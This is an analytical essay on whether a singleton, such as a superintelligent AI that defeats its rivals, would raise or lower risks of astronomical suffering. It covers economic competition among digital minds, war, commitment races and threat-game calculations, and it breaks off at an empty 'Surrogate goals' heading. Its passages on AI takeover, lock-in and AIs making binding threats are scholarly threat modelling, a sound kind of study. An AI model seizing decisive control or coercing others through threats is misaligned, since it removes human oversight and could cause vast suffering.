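# Whether a global singleton raises or lowers the risk of astronomical suffering

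## What a singleton is and what counts as astronomical suffering

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency holds the highest authority and no rival can challenge it. It could be a world republic, a global dictatorship or a machine far more intelligent than any human. People who study the long-run future disagree about whether a singleton would raise or lower the risk of astronomical suffering, meaning severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Some hold that only a single authority could keep competition, war and neglect from causing such suffering. Others fear that the cruelty or mistakes of an authority that answers to nobody outside itself could last forever.

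Much of the writing on the subject comes from a small number of philosophers and research groups, several of whom mainly aim to prevent suffering. They reason mostly from hypothetical cases, because nothing on this scale has ever happened.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) attributes two powers to the agency at the top. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

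A singleton is defined by what it can do, whatever its form, so the term covers much more than world government, which is only one kind. Bostrom would also count a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed, or a world with no central office in which every advanced culture has come to share the same values. A singleton's inhabitants could still pursue goals as varied as those of citizens in a liberal democracy. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody can safely hold back alone.

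The definition is stricter than the everyday idea. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. This matters here because most of the suffering at issue lies in futures where civilisation has spread to other stars, and a power that controlled only Earth might have stopped being a singleton by then. The universe could also contain many singletons, if they were too far apart to affect one another.

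### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question and thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, but he gives no date or numerical probability.

He starts with the historical trend toward larger political units. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and now there are regional alliances and international bodies as well. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. Better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence could make it easier for one power to control the rest. An agency that gained a decisive lead in artificial intelligence, or in building machines at the molecular scale, could use that lead to keep others from catching up. People might also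 come to want a singleton if coordination problems grew worse, especially after a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He thinks a singleton with good enough security technology might be perpetually stable once formed.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Political units have grown, but their growth could stop when two are left, or ten. The League and the United Nations are evidence that disaster prompts attempts at world order, but neither came close to having the two powers in the definition. The argument from a decisive lead doesn't depend on the historical trend, and later writers rely on it most. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, think that neither a world government nor a convergence of values is particularly likely to arrive soon, and treat a superintelligent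 machine as the most likely route to a singleton.

Other factors could make a singleton less likely. Bostrom mentions cryptography, which could make centralised control harder, and deliberate resistance by people who judge the project too dangerous. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on future suffering, guesses in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* that a world of many actors with different goals could well persist for a very long time. Even if a singleton is improbable, we can still ask whether it would be better or worse than the alternative, though its probability affects how pressing the question is.

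### The definition of an s-risk

Researchers call a risk of astronomical suffering an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor define it as a risk whose adverse outcome would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

The scale of astronomical suffering is based on estimates of how large future populations could be. Sotala and Gloor cite one estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and another that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. These estimates assume digital minds, which run on computers as either emulated human brains or artificial intelligences. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that whether such minds could suffer is philosophically controversial. If they could, the suffering of even a small fraction of so large a population would exceed that of all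 the victims of past atrocities combined.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population at a given time suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering overwhelms all that Earth has seen.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at a given time have lives dominated by suffering than have lives dominated by happiness.
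- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same holds when one counts everybody who will ever live. Things never get better by enough to make up for the bad lives.

One future can fall under several of these headings. The second and third compare numbers of lives, without measuring how intense the suffering in each life is. The distinction matters for moral theories that weigh happiness against suffering. A classical utilitarian, who subtracts total suffering from total happiness, might accept either of the first two outcomes if it came with a much larger amount of happiness, but could not accept the third.

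A mostly happy future can therefore contain an s-risk. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give an example in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Happy beings outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, yet there are as many unhappy beings as the number of minds one star could support on the estimate above. In Sotala and Gloor's terms, the event produces an astronomical suffering outcome and neither of the other two outcomes.

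Althaus and Gloor instead count suffering as astronomical if it is significant relative to the expected future suffering that people can still influence. Their threshold therefore rises as the forecast gets worse. Sotala and Gloor's threshold is based on suffering in Earth's past and stays fixed, which makes it better for comparing two world orders.

### Three ways it could happen

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by their cause. One type, incidental suffering, is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. The agents responsible are indifferent to it, or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the sacrifices needed. Factory farming is the standard example, because the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals suffer. By 2020 farmers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Even this is not an s-risk in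 Baumann's sense, since the total would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. An economy that ran on digital workers, and trained them with something like pain because pain was efficient, might cause suffering on that scale.

Agential suffering is suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge, or to carry out a threat. In an escalating war, for instance, one side might threaten to create vast numbers of tormented minds unless the other yields.

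Natural suffering occurs without any powerful agent causing it. Wild animals endure hunger, disease and predation, and if such life were common on other planets, the total suffering could be astronomical. Baumann worries less about this type because nobody has yet observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source to appear. If people carried wild animals to other planets, he would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

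He offers all these cases as informed guesses. They might cover only a small part of the real danger, just as a medieval scholar's list of future weapons would have missed the atomic bomb. An argument that a singleton would prevent one particular scenario therefore matters less than an argument that it would remove a condition many scenarios depend on.

### Risk factors

For the same reason Baumann also looks for conditions that would make s-risks in general more likely or more severe. His list in the piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk has four entries:

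- Advanced technology, and space colonisation above all, gives civilisation the capacity to produce suffering on this scale in the first place.
- People may make too little effort at prevention. They may fail to see the danger in time, competition may punish whoever spends resources on safeguards, or the powerful may simply not care, especially where the victims are animals or digital minds.
- Security and law enforcement may be too weak to stop those who want to do harm.
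- Values may diverge so far that factions cannot compromise. Conflicts then escalate, and it becomes more likely that at least one faction has terrible aims.

Another factor is the presence of malevolent traits in powerful people, which Baumann treats as central to agential suffering. These traits are Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which psychologists collectively call the Dark Tetrad.

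Competitive pressure, armed conflict and weak law enforcement are problems of a world with many powers, so they count in favour of a singleton. Baumann grants that hostile actors may no longer be a danger once a singleton exists, but adds that agents in the earlier multipolar world would have shaped the singleton. Indifference and malevolence can occur in any world, but they count against a singleton because no other power of equal standing could object or offer refuge. Divergent values could count either way, since a singleton might settle a fair compromise among the factions or might let one faction override the rest.

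The factors interact, so adding up the entries on each side won't show whether a singleton raises or lowers the risk. Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one. When one thing goes wrong, others can compensate. Even a low level of concern for suffering could do a lot of good if political institutions took everyone's concerns into account, and a properly enforced rule against deliberate harm could prevent the worst outcomes even among people who share few values. These are his judgements, with no data behind them. If he is right, the effect of a singleton depends heavily on which other factors are present when it forms.

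### The question

Does a singleton raise or lower the chance of astronomical suffering, or its expected amount, compared with a lasting multipolar world, where several independent powers exist and none can control the rest?

The chance of astronomical suffering and the expected amount can move in opposite directions. The expected amount is the suffering in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and summed. Suppose, for illustration, that a multipolar world has a 10% chance of a catastrophe causing 1 unit of suffering, and a singleton has a 2% chance of one causing 20 units. The singleton makes catastrophe five times less likely, but expected suffering rises from 0.1 to 0.4 units. Which world is safer can therefore depend on whether "safer" means a lower chance of catastrophe or less expected suffering.

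This sum includes only suffering. Tomasik (2011) also leaves happiness aside in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, where he estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. A singleton could score badly on this measure and still be worth having on other grounds.

The word "lasting" also matters, because it means that civilisation survives in both of the worlds being compared. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that measures against one risk may increase another. A singleton that saved humanity from extinction would also allow suffering that extinction would have ruled out. That effect concerns whether there is a future at all, so it is best kept separate from the comparison of the two orders.

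The answer may also differ among Sotala and Gloor's three outcomes. They report an argument by Carl Shulman about civilisations that devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take the same amount of energy to produce, a slight preference for benevolence is enough to make total happiness exceed total suffering. Net suffering would then be unlikely unless an uncompassionate singleton prevented anyone from producing the pleasure. But Sotala and Gloor observe that the same technology would let one civilisation extort another by threatening to create suffering, which makes astronomical suffering outcomes more likely. So a world of many powers might have a good balance of happy and unhappy lives but still contain a large absolute quantity of suffering.

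### Who holds which view

Tomasik reports Bostrom's suggestion that only a singleton could prevent competition from replacing human values with whatever competes best, but cautions that a singleton might not carry on those values either. Bostrom has also argued that humanity needs effective global governance and preventive policing to be safe from its own inventions, and Baumann thinks much of this reasoning also applies to s-risks. Sotala and Gloor believe that a superintelligent singleton could prevent almost any outcome, and that a badly programmed one could itself cause astronomical suffering.

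On the opposing side, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a case against world government, arguing that people could not leave it and that it could turn totalitarian. Althaus and Baumann worry about Dark Tetrad traits in whoever holds power, in an essay summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in its guide that the first artificial intelligence able to defeat its rivals and keep its own goals from changing could begin lock-in, a state in which values or institutions have become practically impossible to change.

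Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he lists dangers as well as benefits. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that world government is one of three things that could in principle stop competitive pressure. The others are strong coordination among many powers and a strong defensive advantage, where technology makes territory much easier to hold than to attack.

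## The argument that competition breeds miserable lives

Under competition, whatever works best spreads, and minds that enjoy their lives may not always work best. Bostrom (2004) used this worry to argue for a singleton in *The Future of Human Evolution*.

Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution, having produced minds, language and longer lives so far, will keep leading somewhere good. The past record is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, everyone able to look back would live on one of the remaining planets and would see a long run of success. And even if that success was close to inevitable, the traits that helped creatures spread in the past may not help them in future. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason either to expect the bad cases or to rule them out, and he asks what we could do if they turned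 out to be the default.

### Why income could fall to subsistence

Most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and couples in rich countries would have far more children than they do. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium: human desires evolved under older conditions and haven't adapted to contraception and the welfare state. If technology and society stood still, he expects those desires would adapt, through genes or culture. The Hutterites, a religious sect who reject birth control, already average nine births per woman.

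Modern prosperity depends on output growing faster than population, since average income cannot rise otherwise. Output has outpaced population for two centuries because people want few children and children take many years to grow up. Digital minds would remove both limits on population growth. A copy of an emulated worker is an adult with all the original's skills as soon as it starts running, and Bostrom thinks a population of such minds could double in days or less.

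A worked example shows how fast prosperity could disappear. Suppose average income starts at 100 times subsistence, total output doubles every year, and the number of minds doubles every month. After t months, income per mind, in multiples of subsistence, is

100 × 2^(t/12) ÷ 2^t = 100 × 2^(−11t/12).

This reaches 1 when 11t/12 equals the base-2 logarithm of 100, about 6.64, so t is a little over seven months. By then output has grown by half, but about 150 times as many minds share it.

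Starting richer delays the fall to subsistence only briefly. A society at 10,000 times subsistence would reach it in about fourteen and a half months. Faster growth helps only if it keeps pace with copying. The economist Robin Hanson expects an economy of emulated workers to double every few weeks, but if output doubled every 30 days and the number of minds every three, income per mind would still fall from 100 to 1 in about 22 days. Settling space wouldn't help for long either, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially, while copying increases the population exponentially.

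The example assumes that nobody restrains copying. In a passage from his book on the economics website Econlib, Hanson says wages would fall this far only if enough emulated workers were willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and did not organise to avoid competing with each other. Few people need to be willing, since Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects almost all wages to drop to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 humans have become templates for workers, and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. A government that promised every copy a minimum income and let people copy freely would soon go bankrupt.

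This argument leads to poverty, but poverty for a digital mind differs from human poverty. A human at subsistence is often hungry, cold or ill, while an emulated worker at subsistence earns just enough to pay for computing, energy and cooling, and needn't be in any discomfort.

### Two bleak futures

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes of unrestrained competition. In one, that of the "mindless outsourcers", emulated people start buying mental abilities they used to supply themselves. Someone hires an arithmetic module for the accounts, then a language module, then an executive module to make personal decisions. Those who keep doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose ground to those who don't. The eventual result could be an enormously complex economy in which nobody is conscious.

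He regards this as a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to benefit from all the wealth. But it contains no suffering, so on a measure that counts only suffering, it is better than almost any inhabited future. Most people would consider the outsourcers a terrible outcome, but avoiding them does nothing to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering.

In the other future, minds remain conscious but give up humour, love, art and play because these no longer help them compete. They do non-stop drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way of showing off one's qualities, which is the purpose a peacock's tail serves. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, showing off would be an inefficient way to prove anything.

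This future could contain astronomical suffering, but in the 2004 paper Bostrom calls it only "radically impoverished" and doesn't say that the workers are in pain. A life of repetitive work might be agonising, dull or even quite absorbing. To conclude that the workers would be miserable, the argument needs the further premise that unhappy minds do better work for the resources they use, at least in some jobs.

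### Do unhappy minds work better?

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against imagining how we would feel in the place of emulated workers, because owners could adjust a worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Investors would choose whichever mood gave the best return.

Bostrom thinks the prevalence of human happiness is weak evidence that employers would want happy digital workers. Most people today report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys, which might suggest that happiness is useful. But moods that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not suit digital office workers. Cheerfulness may have spread among humans because it showed others that a person was healthy and well liked, in which case an efficient worker might need less of it. An anxious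 fixation on avoiding mistakes might get more done. He pictures a runner on a steep treadmill who wishes they had not been born, and whose next break, more than 49 years away, will also be their death.

The treadmill is a vivid image, but it isn't evidence that competition will make lives miserable. Bostrom says only that we don't know the future won't be like this. He also says the same economy could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness turns out to be the most productive state for most jobs.

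Hanson thinks something closer to the cheerful version is likely, and writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em" (an em is an emulated mind). Employers would copy the few humans who do best at each job, about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists, and he expects them to be conscientious, agreeable and not at all neurotic. They might work twelve hours of each subjective day, but they would be free of hunger and sickness and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Most working copies would exist only for a short task, often about an hour long. Hanson doesn't make this argument, but that makes the treadmill less likely, because an employer who can start every task with a fresh copy of a rested worker has little reason to keep an exhausted one running for 49 years.

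He also argues that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain to motivate workers, which suggests that it doesn't motivate them well. The economist Bryan Caplan objects, on Econlib (2016), that free workers would quit if their employer hurt them. Where workers couldn't quit, as in the labour systems of Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany, the people in charge used pain freely. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

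I think that is the most damaging objection to Hanson's optimism.

Hanson argues that slavery would bring little profit when wages are already close to the cost of running the worker, since an owner would save little in wages. But this doesn't cover the case where fear gets more work out of the same hardware. So his forecast depends partly on workers having an enforced right to leave.

Bostrom and Hanson also assume different technology. Hanson assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make only limited adjustments. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulated minds would have mostly the same desires as humans, including desires that no longer serve any function. Employers would then choose among existing human temperaments, and they could copy plenty of cheerful, hard-working people. If owners can set moods directly, as Bostrom supposes, our knowledge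 of good human workers is a much poorer guide. Even better engineering might remove the problem, since Bostrom thinks advanced artificial minds may have a system of motivation with no counterpart to pleasure or pain. The danger would then be greatest when owners can reshape feelings but can't yet do without them.

The biology of pain gives the pessimist some support. Sotala and Gloor note that something like pain occurs in a wide variety of animals, apparently because it guides behaviour, and infer that it might be the simplest way to do so. They also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or fighting, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activity like play, which builds skills and friendships. Someone designing obedient workers might want only the specific responses.

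Pain evolved in animals that each had one body to protect. The workers in Hanson's scenario have no biological bodies to injure and could back themselves up every five subjective minutes. Pain's usefulness in animals therefore doesn't show that it would be the most efficient way to guide these workers' behavior.

Selection might even favour contentment. Workers who hate their work may need more supervision, and Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's optimism depends on economic pressure happening to coincide with well-being. That's fair, but the treadmill argument likewise depends on economic pressure happening to coincide with misery. Docility may not indicate happiness either, because competition selects for what workers do, and a worker who suffers quietly is as useful as a happy one with the same output.

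The premise looks unproven, and probably false for most jobs. But even if Hanson is right about the typical worker, there could still be suffering on an astronomical scale. If one star could support 10^25 minds, as estimated, and misery were the most productive state in only one job in 10,000, there would be 10^21 miserable workers around that star, roughly ten billion times the number of humans who have ever lived.

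### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could help

If the default course is bad, Bostrom thinks a society could either prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from arising or change the conditions so that minds with worthwhile lives can compete.

He soon gives up on prevention. Error-correcting codes can stop copying mistakes, but new kinds of character also come from learning, growing up and combining abilities in new ways, and a society that banned all of these would stagnate. Besides, some people alive now would willingly copy themselves and sacrifice leisure to get ahead.

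Changing the conditions is more promising. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies. Bostrom argues that the market might not preserve such lives, even if people value them, because the efficient might rob the rest, values might drift over generations, and everyone might wait for somebody else to pay to keep worthwhile lives in existence.

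A country that adopted this kinder policy alone would grow more slowly than a neighbour without such taxes. In the long run it would dwindle, disappear or drop the policy. It might drop the policy early if it foresaw this. The competition that a government had suppressed at home would return as competition between governments. A singleton has no neighbours, so it can be inefficient without being outcompeted.

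Sotala and Gloor connect this with Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which collects cases such as arms races, overused commons and races to the bottom. In each case, people must either sacrifice something they value or lose to those who will. For example, nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but nobody has the incentive to do this. The essay extends Bostrom's argument well beyond emulated minds and makes it depend less on anyone's bad intentions, since competition could fill a world with suffering that all its inhabitants would have voted against.

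Bostrom's case is weakest at the word "only", which rests on the assumption that a country that grows more slowly must eventually lose its independence or its values. Assadi's other two remedies, coordination among several powers and a strong defensive advantage, could each prevent that loss. A defensive advantage might let a humane country survive indefinitely, but it would protect an abusive neighbour just as well, and the neighbour's workers would be no better off.

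A more modest case for a singleton doesn't require misery to be likely. Bostrom points out that if the emulation economy might go badly wrong, it would be very valuable for someone to be able to intervene and fix it. He would also like workers to be able to escape through death if their lives became permanently worse than nothing. A singleton is one way to provide both, if whoever runs it is willing to use that power.

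### The race for the stars

Competition could also continue on a much larger scale. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading through space. They send out "seeds", which land at stars and grow into colonies that later launch seeds of their own. Nobody enforces claims to empty stars, so whoever arrives first keeps them.

Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony has N/A successful offspring on average. If N/A is greater than 1 at the frontier, some colonists could launch a little earlier, or aim for a slightly more distant star, and accept fewer survivors to pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until N/A falls to 1, when the frontier moves at the highest speed it can sustain and each colony leaves one successor. Colonists who spent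 their surplus on pleasant lives would have fallen behind.

Hanson wrote the paper to explain why we see no aliens, and he makes no claim in it about how the colonists feel. The paper adds to Bostrom's argument by describing how competition could use up vast resources that might have supported good lives. Whether competition would also produce bad lives depends, again, on which minds make the best colonists.

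The model also requires many generations, to give the fastest colonists time to take over the frontier. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, observes that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, while long-range settlement could involve only a few generations and leave less room for selection.

A plan like the one in *Space races* gives competition fewer chances to eliminate anyone. Colonists who care about happiness could also race as hard as everyone else and wait to build good lives until there was nothing left to reach. Instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe's weight.

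Hanson (2008) himself says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, part of a mailing-list exchange about the model, Hanson (1998) estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A singleton that formed after the race had begun might therefore be too late to stop it. One that formed earlier would still have to keep its distant colonies obedient, which is also hard.

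### Competition inside a singleton

A world state would have no outside rivals, but its ministries, firms, provinces and colonies would still compete for budgets and influence, and those that drove their workers hardest might still outcompete the rest. Bostrom accepts that a singleton must also regulate its internal affairs, perhaps with separate tax codes for different kinds of mind and a ban on creating the most dangerous ones. It would have to enforce these rules for as long as it lasted, against subjects who stood to gain by evading them.

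The discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, shows how hard such rules are to design. One participant proposed treating a person and all their copies as a single citizen with a fixed number of votes and one basic income. That citizen would have to support however many copies they chose to make. Another replied that more efficient families would find ways to take resources from the others unless some power held a monopoly on force, which would amount to a singleton. The same critic pointed out that a singleton wouldn't by itself prevent poverty, because if each family gets an equal share, most minds will belong to the families that copy themselves most and will still be poor.

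A ruler with no competitors might also want as much output as possible for its own reasons. Sotala and Gloor's account of pain is about a superintelligent singleton, which builds workers that suffer because this is the most efficient way to get things done, and has no need to empathise with anyone. Such a ruler would be free to choose whether to treat its workers this way.

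## The argument that one authority would end wars and threats

Rival powers may also cause suffering on purpose, not just as a by-product of work, as in the argument about competition. In a war between civilisations that could run digital minds, one side might create suffering as a weapon. A singleton has no rivals to fight, and its supporters count this among its main benefits. The size of this benefit depends on why powerful agents would fight at all, given that war leaves less for everyone to divide.

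### From conflict to suffering

Revenge is the most familiar cause. Many people feel that those who break serious moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and hostility toward other groups can strengthen this feeling. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds this attitude throughout history and infers that it may well persist into the distant future. AIs could also acquire it by imitating human writing or because their training happened to reward it.

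Agents who wish nobody any harm could also end up causing suffering. If two of them fail to reach a compromise, one might hurt minds that the other cares about, simply to show that its threats are serious. The other must then retaliate or lose credibility in later disputes, and the conflict can grow far beyond the original quarrel, leaving both sides worse off.

Arms races also make people careless, which is one reason competitive pressure is on the list of risk factors Baumann wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A developer that spent another year testing how its AI responds to extortion might lose its lead to one that didn't. Bostrom also points out that arms races are costly even when they don't end in war.

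### Why rational agents fight

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) takes three standard explanations of war from the political scientist James Fearon: the sides have private information, they cannot commit to a settlement, or they are fighting over something they cannot divide.

Indivisibility matters least. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, a war would cost each of them 20, and both agree that the first would win 60% of the time. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 60 and 40. Clifton imagines the two sides settling the dispute with a war simulator they both trust instead of fighting.

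Private information is harder to overcome. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Half of all countries are strong and half are weak, and each knows only its own strength. Equally strong countries each have a 50% chance of winning a war, and a strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's type therefore has a 70% chance of winning, so it will refuse any settlement worth less than 70 minus its cost of war. Weak countries would claim to be strong, so a settlement that always keeps the peace has to satisfy two strong countries. Together they would demand at least 140 minus twice the cost of war, but they have only 100 to share. Peace is therefore guaranteed only if war costs each side at least 20. Clifton cites a general result of this kind by Fey and Ramsay, which states that a peaceful settlement exists if and only if the costs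 of war are large enough.

That is mildly reassuring about the worst wars, which should be the easiest to settle. But the result counts only costs that the decision-makers care about. If the victims are digital minds that neither side values, their suffering gives the two sides no more reason to settle.

The inability to commit can cause conflict even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose the country with a 60% chance of winning today expects that chance to fall to 30% within a decade. Its rival promises to respect today's borders but will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. A war now is worth 40 to the declining country, while a war later would be worth only 10. The rival could by then hold it to a settlement worth little more than 10, so the declining country may choose to fight now. Clifton reports an experiment by Quek in which people playing a war game fought much more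 often when nobody could enforce their agreements. An authority above both sides could enforce such agreements.

### Commitments made in haste

Better ways of making commitments can make the problem worse, even though they might seem to solve it. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed toward each other, and a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do it first, and if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

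Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises this to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created the options they now face. Such an agent gives in to whoever has already committed. It also wants to commit before others do, and so before it has had time to think or find out whom it will be dealing with. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, and no division can satisfy both.

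The danger comes mostly from ignorance, since well-informed players would grow more careful as the stakes rose. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a driver who swerves while the other dares loses 1, the daring driver gains 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. In one equilibrium, each driver dares 10% of the time, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. If each lost 1,000 in a crash instead, they would dare only once in a thousand games and crash once in a million. Each driver's average loss from crashes would fall from 0.1 to 0.001 per game, even though each crash was a hundred times worse. Agents in a commitment race don't become more careful in this way because they bind themselves before working out the risks.

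An agent can also make greedy demands unprofitable without fighting over every one. Suppose it considers half of a prize of 10 to be fair, and someone demands 6. If it accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, the other side can expect slightly under 5, less than it would get by asking for half. But this works smoothly only if both sides agree on what is fair. If each believes it deserves 6, they will sometimes destroy the prize. Kokotajlo is unsure how serious commitment races will be, and nobody has observed one between powerful AIs.

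### A threat game

Threats combine both problems. Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a target and says it will inflict 100 worth of harm if the target refuses. Most targets would rather comply. But 20% have committed to never giving in, and they cannot prove it. If they could, the threatener would leave them alone.

The threatener has a credibility problem of its own. Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat costs something and gains nothing, so on a strict analysis a rational target would call the bluff. Clifton lists several reasons why the bluff might be real. A threatener may have a reputation to keep up, it may have some humanlike readiness to punish at its own expense, or it may have bound itself in advance. Assume that it has bound itself, and that carrying out the threat costs it k. On average a threat brings in

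0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × k = 8 − 0.2k,

which is positive whenever k is less than 40. So threatening pays, and one threat in five ends in the harm. Each threat costs targets 28 on average, 8 in payments and 20 in harm, to gain the threatener at most 8.

A different share of refusers changes both how often threats pay and how often they end badly:

| Share of targets who refuse | Threatening pays if k is below | Average harm per threat |
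|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 5 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 80 |

Refusing to give in to threats protects targets only when enough of them refuse. Until then, each additional target who refuses suffers a harm of 100 instead of giving up 10. The less a threatener loses by carrying out a threat, the more targets must refuse. This makes digital minds worrying, because an agent with plenty of spare computing power might be able to torment a great many of them at little loss to itself. If that loss, k, were 1, threats would still benefit the threatener on average until about 91% of targets refused.

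### What a singleton would change

A threatener needs the means to do harm and safety from punishment. Under a singleton, no outside power has either. Subjects might still threaten one another, but the authority can make threats unprofitable without catching everyone who makes them. If it caught half of all threateners in the game above, any penalty worth more than 16 would give threatening a negative expected payoff, even if carrying out the threat did not reduce the threatener's payoff. It could also prevent people from making dangerous binding commitments. Clifton observes that existing law already does some of this, since a threatener usually cannot arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat.

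The argument is strong but incomplete. A single dominant power would also have no rivals to race, so it could take as long as it liked over precautions. Clifton agrees that a single dominant actor looks better at first sight for preventing conflict, provided it has already achieved dominance. But he doubts that the analysis is so simple, because scholars of international relations have long debated which distributions of power are safest.

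### The war to found it

Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be risky and cause serious losses where opponents have significant power, and that trying to prevent one could cause serious losses too. The commitment problem is at its worst here. The victor in an ordinary war has some reason to keep its promises, because the loser may recover and can look for allies. A power that submits to a singleton can rely only on the singleton's promises. Anyone who expects a rival to achieve permanent supremacy therefore has an unusually strong motive to attack first.

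Whether founding a singleton is worth the risk depends partly on how long a multipolar world would stay dangerous. Suppose that founding one brings a 10% chance of a terrible war, and that a multipolar world has a 0.1% chance of an equally terrible war each year. After a little over a century, the multipolar world's cumulative risk would be greater. But if its annual risk halved every fifty years, as rivals learned to bargain better, its total risk would never exceed about 7%, and founding the singleton would be more dangerous. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, which weakens the argument that a singleton would lower the total risk of war over a long enough future.

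A war between interstellar civilisations could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, whereas a founding war on Earth, fought before anyone could run digital minds in large numbers, could hardly do so, though it might kill billions of people. This favours early unification over late, but the qualities that win a founding war may be poor ones in a permanent ruler. A voluntary union would avoid the war, but the rivals would first have to solve much the same bargaining problem that the singleton was supposed to solve for them.

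### Threats that would remain

If an alien civilisation came within reach, a power that had unified humanity would again have to bargain with others, and might have the resources of many stars to lose. Baumann thinks that distant civilisations might find it very hard to attack each other physically. Distance wouldn't do much to prevent threats, however, because a threatener can torment minds on its own territory, where the target cannot rescue them. How much this matters depends on whether such neighbours exist, which is unknown.

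Coercion can also continue within a singleton. Clifton suggests ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets as case studies in how threats work, and all of these occur in countries with police forces. A singleton could be secure against every challenge to its supremacy and still have a good deal of crime among its subjects. A criminal with a hidden computer could hold digital minds hostage, although holding an astronomical number would take far more hardware, which would be much harder to hide. The ruler is probably the larger danger, because the ruler can threaten everyone and nobody can punish the ruler for it.

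Baumann says it is unclear whether wider moral concern reduces deliberately inflicted suffering, and notes that more compassion may even increase it. In the threat game, there is no point in threatening to torment digital minds unless the target cares about them. Moral progress could thus reduce the suffering that people cause through neglect but give extortionists more leverage. This is a reason to want protection from threats in place before concern for digital minds becomes widespread, and a singleton would be one way to provide it.

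### Surrogate goals

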